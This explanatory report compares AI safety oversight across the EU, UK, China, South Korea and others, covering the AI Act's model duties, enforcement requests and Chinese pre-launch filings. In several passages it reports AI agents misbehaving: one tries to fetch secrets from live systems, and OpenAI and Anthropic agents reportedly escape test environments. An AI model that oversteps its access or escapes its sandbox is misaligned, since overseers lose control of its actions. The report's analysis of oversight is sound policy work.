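# How governments oversee AI safety: binding regulation compared with convening and voluntary commitments

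## What is the difference between overseeing AI companies and convening them?

Governments have tried to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe in two broad ways. They pass laws that place duties on the companies that build it. They also bring those companies together with researchers and other states, and get them to agree to testing and voluntary commitments. Most governments now do some of each, though the mix varies widely.

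OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a small number of other companies, mostly American or Chinese, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These are called frontier models, and the companies are called frontier developers. The models write software and help with medical research. They can also find weaknesses in computer systems, and governments fear that they could help someone make a biological weapon or slip out of human control. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) pointed out that most of the world had no insight into what a few countries and laboratories were building. Overseeing and convening are both partly attempts to give outsiders more of that insight.

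*Direct oversight* means that the law places duties on AI companies and an authority can check compliance and punish breaches. *Convening* means that a government brings companies, researchers and other states together to agree on voluntary commitments, testing and research, without imposing duties.

The difference matters most when a company does not want to cooperate. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators can demand information, appoint outside experts to examine a model, order fixes and ultimately block the model across Europe, according to a September 2026 report in The Indian Express. Britain has no comparable law for frontier models. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out his plans to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the AI Security Institute, according to 10 Downing Street's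 *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine in the EU, whereas in Britain it risks bad publicity and perhaps a law later.

Convening can still be useful. Britain's AI Security Institute is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate. It tests the most powerful models before release, and the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A government with good testers and cooperative companies may well learn more about a model than a regulator with strong powers but few staff.

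### Terms that both approaches use

A model's *training compute* is the total number of simple calculations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers like this number because a developer knows it before anyone has tested the model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that South Korea's AI Basic Act defines its "high-performance" category partly by a threshold ten times higher, 10^26. A compute threshold is only a proxy for risk, since it measures how much computation went into a model, and a model below the threshold can still be dangerous.

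*Pre-deployment evaluation* is testing before release. Testers might check whether a model can break into a practice network unaided, or whether a persistent user can get it to comply with requests it first refused. A *safety framework* is a document that describes how a developer assesses severe risks and what it will do if it finds them, such as delaying a release. In a convening system the framework is a voluntary commitment, but California's 2025 law requires the largest frontier developers to publish one and follow it, so the consequences of ignoring a framework differ considerably between the two approaches.

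An *incident report* is a developer's notice to an authority that its AI caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Near misses are awkward to write into law. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) at his company, HelmGuard, that tried to fetch secrets from live systems until the company's defences stopped it. HelmGuard was using the agent rather than training a frontier model, but a developer would also face the question of whether to report an incident that caused no harm. Under Britain's pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, Miller writes, any report of such a near miss would be voluntary. The government said on 12 October that it would look at how to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

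### Four tests

"Regulated" and "voluntary" are loose labels, and governments have reasons to stretch both. Four questions sort the arrangements better.

One difference is whether the rules are legally binding. An act of parliament does not settle this by itself, since Japan's AI statute, passed in 2025, has no fines or criminal penalties. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework gives companies detailed guidance on human involvement and internal governance, but it is voluntary.

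A rule can apply to an AI model or to its uses. A rule about uses binds, say, a bank that screens loan applicants with AI, while a rule about models binds the developer, whatever its customers do. The distinction matters a lot for frontier risks, because a dangerous capability exists before anyone has chosen a use for the model. According to a July 2026 commentary in Observer, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority covers finance and its Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data, but nobody can yet say which regulator is responsible for an AI agent that fits no existing remit. Rules about models have gaps too. The Indian Express reports that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a European release, although testing is when a developer first finds out what a model can do.

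One difference is whether the authority can obtain evidence without the company's consent. The usual tool is a *request for information*, a formal demand for documents or answers. An authority without this power sees only what the company chooses to show. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the firm Datactic, said in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that developers had given outside evaluators some access but were unlikely to open up fully by choice. He wants Britain to consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

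Overseeing also differs from convening in whether the authority can act on what it finds. A testing institute that discovers a serious flaw might only be able to tell the developer. British ministers seem to have noticed this problem. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

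An arrangement that meets every test for frontier models is direct oversight in the full sense. Plenty of arrangements meet one or two.

### Where the split came from

In 2023 the British government published a white paper that asked existing regulators to apply five common principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, within their own sectors, and it did not create a general AI regulator. That November it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. A week before the summit, Chatham House judged that Britain would rely at first on "convening power and example-setting" and that a binding international regime was never a likely result.

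The EU was already well into writing a law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in early 2021, about 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, with problems such as facial recognition in mind. Legislators then revised the draft to cover general-purpose models, and the act entered into force in August 2024. So the two approaches began as responses to different problems. The EU started with harm to people's rights and added frontier models late, while the UK's summit was about frontier models from the start. At the time, few officials anywhere could have said what a law on those models should require.

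The case for direct oversight is that it makes companies answer to someone other than themselves and holds them all to the same duties, including those that would never have signed a voluntary pledge. The Observer commentary adds that a company can build a compliance programme more easily around a fixed law, even a demanding one, than around an official's discretion. The drawback is that a fixed law becomes outdated. The EU's duties for high-risk uses of AI were due to apply in August 2026, but legislators postponed them to December 2027.

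Supporters of convening say it offers speed, technical learning and cooperation. Prabhakar and colleagues partly agree, citing Singapore, whose guidance can change faster than legislation and can help firms before anyone agrees on what to make compulsory. Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026, while other governments were still working out whether their existing rules covered agents. Cooperation also extends beyond a national regulator's jurisdiction. Burnham wants common international principles before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and he hopes the G20 countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027.

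Before the first summit, Chatham House warned of this approach's weakness, which is that an arrangement loose enough for everyone to join may lack the power to enforce anything. Speed is also a better argument for guidance than for diplomacy, because a ministry can revise a guidance document in months, whereas the Manchester Compact is at least a year away. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) also reports that he accepted the existing approach might not always be sufficient.

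### Comparing whole countries

In their August 2026 framework for scoring the AI policies of seven countries and the EU, Prabhakar and colleagues argue for assessing a government's whole "portfolio" rather than classifying a country by its best-known law. A portfolio contains every official instrument that the government has in force or has adopted by a stated date, including statutes, guidance, budgets and the mandates of public bodies. A statute can create a duty before anyone has written the rules that set out its working details. Guidance can describe a practice more precisely than any statute, even though it carries no penalty. In South Korea, for example, people's rights over automated decisions come from the data protection law, not the AI Basic Act. A well-known instrument may also no longer be in force, as with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which ended in January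 2025.

The framework has 25 criteria in five categories. An evaluator scores each sub-criterion from 1 (no provision found) to 5 (fully specified), cites the provision that justifies the score, and marks the item "not scorable" if the sources are inconclusive. The overall result is a weighted average in which each category counts for a fifth. Prabhakar and colleagues use one sub-criterion, legal status, to show how legal force differs from quality. The EU's and South Korea's acts would each get a 5 and Singapore's framework a 2, but these scores don't measure how good each text's advice is.

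The scores do not measure enforcement or outcomes, as Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge. Soft rules that companies follow can score too low, and a well-drafted law can score highly even if its regulator does nothing. The EU's act, for example, gets top marks for legal force, but The Indian Express counts only about 40 people in the AI safety unit of the office meant to carry out many of its rules. The default weights also give little importance to enforceability, which is what separates the two approaches. It is one of six criteria in its category, so it makes up a thirtieth of the total. The method also leaves out state and provincial law unless the evaluator declares otherwise, so an assessment of the United States would omit California by default. Nobody has yet published scores for full portfolios, so the framework is more useful for examining policies than for ranking them.

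Taken as portfolios, and judged by powers on paper in early December 2026, eight jurisdictions compare as follows.

| Jurisdiction | Legally binding? | Model or uses? | Evidence without consent? | Power to act on findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Both | Yes: demands for information, outside evaluators | Yes: orders, fines, blocking a model |
| China | Yes, across several measures; no single AI law | Mainly services offered to the public | Yes: security assessments, inspections | Yes, partly through cybersecurity and data law |
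| South Korea | Yes | Both | Yes: ministry investigations | Yes: corrective orders, fines |
| United Kingdom | No AI statute; sector law binds | Uses; model testing is by agreement | Only within existing regulators' remits | Only within existing regulators' remits |
| Japan | A statute without penalties | AI development and use generally | No: the government can request information | Guidance and public disclosure |
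| Singapore | No; data protection law binds separately | Mainly companies' own practices | Not under the AI frameworks | Not under the AI frameworks |
| US federal government | No AI statute; existing law binds | Uses, plus some controls on models | No general power over frontier models | In part, through export controls |
| California | Yes | Models, through their developers | In part: compulsory reports, no routine inspection | Yes: civil penalties |

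Prabhakar and colleagues cover every row except California's, but they say little about investigative powers in Asia. The relevant texts on those powers are China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which oblige providers to cooperate with inspections, and South Korea's AI Basic Act, which lets the science ministry investigate suspected breaches. California's row is based on its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53.

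The US federal government is the oddest entry in the table. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend access to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and restored it three weeks later. Observer treats the episode as typical of a government that prefers fast executive tools to written rules. By the fourth test, the suspension shows real power over a frontier model. But it does little for equal treatment, because there was no published AI rule from which the next company could learn what would trigger the same order.

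Britain's row could change soon, though commentators disagree about how much. On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and impose sanctions on those that refuse. If Smith is right, Britain would meet the third and fourth tests for many frontier models. Miller, writing a month later, describes a much narrower power to gather information after an incident in which someone lost oversight or control of an AI agent. Both are opinion pieces. Miller reports that when an MP asked what sort of case the clause was meant to cover, the minister in charge had no example ready and suggested he might reply by letter. Much will depend on the secondary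 legislation and industry consultation that are due to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. At the start of December the bill was still pending, and the government had set no timetable for a dedicated AI law.

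## What does European Union law require of AI developers, and how has it been enforced?

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI models separately from their uses. The rules on uses ban a few practices, such as social scoring, and place heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. National authorities enforce most of these rules. The rules on models apply to companies that develop general-purpose models. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them. Frontier developers have had to follow the rules on models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, so the enforcement record up to early December covers four months.

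### Which models the rules cover

The act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of product. Nobody can measure significant generality directly, so the Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a rule of thumb that treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A chess program does not qualify, however much computation went into training it, because it only plays chess.

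The duties fall on the "provider", meaning the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. A business that adapts someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. Because the definition depends on putting a model on the EU market, research and testing before a European release are exempt.

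Far fewer models count as posing systemic risk. The act presumes systemic risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the guideline figure for general-purpose models. Engineers estimate training compute as roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

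The act allows for the presumption being wrong in either direction. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and number of business users. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU's threshold is lower than those in American state bills and concludes that the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any current state law. The designation power partly answers the complaint that compute is a poor proxy for danger. It helps less when a developer understates its compute, because the developer supplies that figure.

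Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). This extension matters less each month because frontier developers replace their models quickly.

### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must write technical documentation for the AI Office and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. These duties do not require developers to assess whether their models are dangerous.

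The training summary follows an official template and is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the passage of the act reproduced in the Commission's *Recital 108*, the AI Office monitors whether a provider has a copyright policy and a summary, but does not check the training data work by work. This makes it harder for the office to catch a provider whose summary is vague than one that publishes no summary.

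Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, and these are the core of the EU's frontier safety law:

- The provider must evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
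- It must protect both the model and the buildings and machines that hold it against theft and tampering.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a fairly broad set of systemic risks: disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, the harmful manipulation of people, and threats to their fundamental rights. But Article 55 specifies no test a model must pass and no level of risk at which selling it becomes illegal. A company would struggle to tell from the article alone when it had done enough to comply.

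### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is supposed to fill that gap. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties it covers are legally binding. Those that sign and follow it get a "reduced burden and increased legal certainty", according to EU Reporter. A company that doesn't sign has to find another way to convince the AI Office that it meets these duties, and the Commission warned in its guidelines that such companies might receive more requests for information. The code is a stopgap until Europe's standards bodies write formal standards for these duties.

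Under the safety chapter, the company writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks, always including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It estimates how likely and severe each risk is, partly by running tests, and compares the results with the acceptance criteria it already set in its framework. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, or else withhold or withdraw the model. When it releases a model, it must give the AI Office a model report explaining why it judged the remaining risks acceptable.

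The main weakness of the procedure is that the company chooses its own acceptance criteria. A developer with lax criteria could follow every step and still release a dangerous model. The AI Office can read the criteria and object, which no one could do under a purely voluntary framework, but it has to know enough about the model to justify its objection.

A developer's deadline for first reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

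It is less clear whether the act requires outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that it obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). CSIS, however, finds no mandate for third-party evaluations in the act's own text. The commitment comes from the code, which tells signatories to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Virkkunen's description therefore fits the signatories, but a company that never signed could dispute it, and no court has ruled on the question.

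The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright provisions. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. The large Chinese developers were also missing. A year later, the European Commission still wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that "most of the relevant providers" had signed. Refusing to sign didn't exempt Meta from Article 55, which is the main practical difference between this code and an ordinary voluntary pledge.

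### From a request to a fine

Since 2025, the AI Office has held talks with developers that it calls "technical compliance dialogues". The Commission describes these as its first tool of choice and says that formal powers are for cases where the talks are not enough.

The Commission's first formal power, under Article 91, is to request information. It can demand the documentation that a developer has to keep, plus anything else needed to check compliance. In each request, the Commission states the legal basis and purpose, sets a deadline, and warns of fines for wrong or misleading answers.

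Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself when the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or deeper access, including to the source code. The act's recitals also provide for independent experts to carry out evaluations on the AI Office's behalf (European Union, 2024). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes Article 92 as a power to evaluate models before release. That may overstate the power, given the exemption for models still in development.

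If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 allows it to require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can avoid this by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, where a company can settle an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without any formal finding that it broke the law. This approach is attractive for AI safety because a negotiated fix may arrive years before a final judgment.

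Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap once turnover passes €500 million. Lawfare calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The same ceiling appears to apply to companies that ignore a request. Lawfare gives a lower figure for that offence, 1% or €7.5 million, but the law-firm account on Mondaq gives 3% or €15 million. The text of Article 101 supports Mondaq, since it lists ignored requests and refused access alongside breaches of the main duties. With a 1% ceiling, the maximum fine for a large developer that withheld evidence of a serious breach would be a third of the maximum for the breach itself.

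The rules for AI models don't let the AI Office search a company's offices. Mondaq reports that the Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates AI *systems* under its exclusive responsibility, which include products built by the company that made the underlying model. A frontier developer's chatbot would usually qualify, but it is unclear whether an unreleased model running in a laboratory would.

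### The requests of August 2026

Informal pressure had produced mixed results before the enforcement powers began. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information, even the training summary that the law already required (Bertuzzi, 2026).

The office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The Commission's statements fit that date. Virkkunen said in an interview published on 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak,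 2026) reports that a spokesman said the same day that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq dates the requests to Saturday 29 August, three days after the Commission had confirmed them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

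The Commission sent the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it asked how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. She would not name the recipients, but said some providers did not receive the questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

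A separate group of requests dealt with copyright and went to developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv puts this group alone at more than 30 companies, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier used the same figure for both subjects together, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Mätzler says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, so the two groups may overlap considerably. The number of companies that had to answer safety questions is not public but is probably small, and the larger part of the EU's first enforcement action concerned copyright paperwork.

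The documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU procedure, a simple request is usually the mildest kind, and a formal decision follows if the company does not cooperate. Euractiv describes a similar escalation here. Companies are legally obliged to answer, but a company that does not reply risks a fine only after the Commission sends another request.

Companies replied, and Virkkunen said in Lisbon in November that the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO. In March, a large developer could still put off an awkward question without consequence. The answers remain confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they contain anything the office had not already heard in the dialogues.

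### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

The EU was in a weak position when it sought access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a few months before its enforcement powers began. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the model's release to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help, so European governments had good reason to want to know what it could do to their own systems. By May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only public authority in Europe that had tested the model directly, although it has no legal power to demand anything from developers.

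OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, which made the comparison more awkward. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, Regnier avoided the question. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that by June Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

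Supporters of convening could fairly cite this episode. Britain had built a team of testers and a working relationship with the companies, and it got access when an alarming model appeared. The EU had a statute but could only request access. In the EU's defence, the statute's powers had not yet started. Virkkunen said in June that access would become mandatory from August where the Commission needed it, and Article 92 provides for this.

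But a right of access is only useful to an authority that can test the model safely. A copy of Mythos, or an unrestricted connection to it, would be valuable to any criminal or foreign intelligence service. In May, Regnier could not say in any detail how the EU would protect such access. In September, etailment reported that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, which means it had the legal right before it had the facilities.

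The office is also short of staff. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety in June, according to Pisonero Hernández. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser. It can also hire outside help. An earlier European Commission FAQ mentions a tender for technical assistance that includes testing the safety of AI agents, though it describes the Commission's regulatory thinking on agents as preliminary.

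Another government's rules can also obstruct enforcement. In June, American export controls barred everyone except US citizens from using Mythos, according to CSIS. If those controls had still been in force in August, a European demand for access could have left Anthropic unable to comply with both, and the AI Act has no provision for resolving such a conflict.

### The delay to the rules on high-risk uses

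While the model rules were coming into force, EU legislators postponed the other half of the act. They did it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before many of the high-risk duties would have started. The act now applies in these stages:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
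| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the model duties; labelling rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in areas such as hiring, credit and policing |
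| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys |

The European Commission originally expected all the rules to apply by August 2027. The amendments delayed the rules on hiring, credit and similar uses by 16 months, and those on regulated products by a year. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) finds two reasons in the recitals: late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The act states its high-risk duties in general terms, such as adequate accuracy and human oversight, so companies need the standards to know what will count as adequate. As for the authorities, member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission who their single contact point for market surveillance was. A European Parliament briefing, cited in 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), found that only eight had done so by March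 2026.

These are respectable reasons, since companies would have faced duties that nobody could define precisely, enforced by authorities that in some countries barely existed. But the delay has a lasting drawback. According to Legal 500, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start will fall under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The new dates are fixed and don't depend on whether the standards are ready, so Legal 500 advises companies not to plan for another extension. But legislators postponed these duties a few days before they were due, and some companies may well plan on another delay.

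The delay matters less for frontier safety than its publicity suggests, because the amendments did not change the timetable for Articles 53 and 55. It still removes some indirect pressure on AI developers. Until December 2027, for example, a bank whose high-risk duties have been postponed has less reason to press its AI supplier for evidence about the model's weaknesses.

The amendments also tightened the law in places. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the new ban on "nudification" systems carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. For harms that spread through a platform, the Commission has so far been quicker to use an older law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act. It used that law to send questions to Google, Apple and Meta about nudification apps on the day the ban took effect. In January,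 it had opened an investigation under the same law into X over sexual images made with the Grok chatbot, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### What the law has changed so far

The leading AI developers would probably have safety frameworks even without the AI Act. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the act entered into force, twenty companies promised to publish such frameworks. The EU added a regulator that receives the framework and the model report and can ask questions about them. The Commission says its dialogues with developers have aimed to improve how they assess and reduce risks. That is plausible, but the talks are private, and no published example shows a developer changing a safeguard or delaying a release because of them.

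Mandatory incident reports are a clearer gain. Virkkunen confirmed to ECO that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent reports under the act about AI agents that escaped their test environments. She also said the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission asked the two companies further questions.

The stronger powers are untested. By early December the Commission had announced no model evaluation under Article 92, no required measure or market restriction under Article 93, and no fine under Article 101. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that formal proceedings might begin within weeks, while a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Four months is too short to call this a failure. The EU's Digital Markets Act began to bind the largest technology platforms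 in March 2024, and the first fines came 13 months later. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under that law, etailment reports, so it is willing to fine a large American company once it has built a case.

Critics are already pressing the Commission to move faster. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders that calls on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The signatories include several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, including their compute use and test results, and they want the EU to be able to check these declarations. This demand is the more important one, because the Commission could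 fine a company for false information only after discovering that it was false, and 40 people reading questionnaires are unlikely to do that often.

The biggest legal uncertainty is how the act applies to testing inside the companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the act covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. If the research exemption covers a model until its European release, the AI Office gains its strongest powers only after the developer has run its riskiest experiments. Bloomberg's sources suggest avoiding this problem by treating an escape during internal research as a failure of the risk assessment that the act requires of developers. The Commission has not yet had to defend that reading in court.

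## How do China and South Korea regulate AI companies?

China and South Korea both place binding duties on AI companies, but for different reasons and at different stages. Chinese companies must put a chatbot through a government review before the public can use it, and the review mostly concerns the chatbot's output. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lets companies launch first and work out for themselves which duties apply. The Korean government has postponed most penalties for at least a year.

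### China's review before launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship, has issued rules for one technology after another. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* lists rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, and rules on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and similar media), which require providers to verify their users' real identities. The most important text for AI developers is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.

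A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing. In practice that catches nearly every public chatbot. The company goes through four steps:

1. It tests its training data and its model against a government standard and writes an assessment report.
2. It submits the report to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its rules for annotating training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
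3. Provincial officials review the documents and try out the model, then pass the case to the national CAC.
4. The CAC completes the filing and issues a number, which the company must display in the product together with the model's name.

Filing works much like a licence, because a company can't lawfully open such a service to the public without it. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement, because the company must also file its algorithm with the central CAC. If an app merely calls a filed model through a programming interface, its developer registers with only the local office, according to Digital Policy Alert.

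The *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, require a company to reject a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Staff must then check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The company must also test the model on a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and 90% of its answers must be acceptable.

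The committee also set limits on refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of a second set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse all political questions. A national standard with the same general approach has applied since November 2025.

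The 2024 document sorts 31 risks into five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The first group includes subverting state power and harming national unity. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials tested the models with their own questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

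By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered another 955 apps or functions built on filed models, according to a notice from the CAC (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The number of filed services grew from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025), and to 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot are on the list. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that the total is not a count of models or companies. The CAC's notices cover only completed filings, so outsiders can't work out how often it rejects a service or asks for changes.

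Apple, one of the world's richest companies, went through the same filing procedure as everyone else, and its experience suggests that the filing matters commercially. Apple launched Apple Intelligence, the AI features of its iPhones, in the United States in October 2024. It completed the Chinese filing on 8 July 2026, according to IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). That October, the article described the Chinese launch as still to come and said the filing might speed it up. Apple also had to find a local partner, and chose Alibaba, so the CAC may not be responsible for the whole delay.

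### Labels and artificial companions

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese rules have required two kinds of label on AI-generated content. One is visible or audible to the user, such as a caption or a spoken notice. The other is stored in the file's metadata and identifies the provider. Platforms must check uploaded files for this hidden label and warn viewers if they find it. If they find no label but see other signs of AI generation, they must mark the content as suspected AI. Providers can give users a copy without the visible label on request if they explain the user's responsibilities and keep a record for six months.

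A newer set of rules, in force since 15 July 2026, covers "human-like interaction services", such as AI companions that imitate a personality and form an emotional bond with the user. The draft that the CAC published in December 2025 would have required providers to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, hand the conversation to a human if a user threatened suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. According to People's Daily's *Global AI Governance* (2026), the draft also proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under official supervision. The CAC counted one human-like interaction service among the 133 services that completed filings in September and October 2026.

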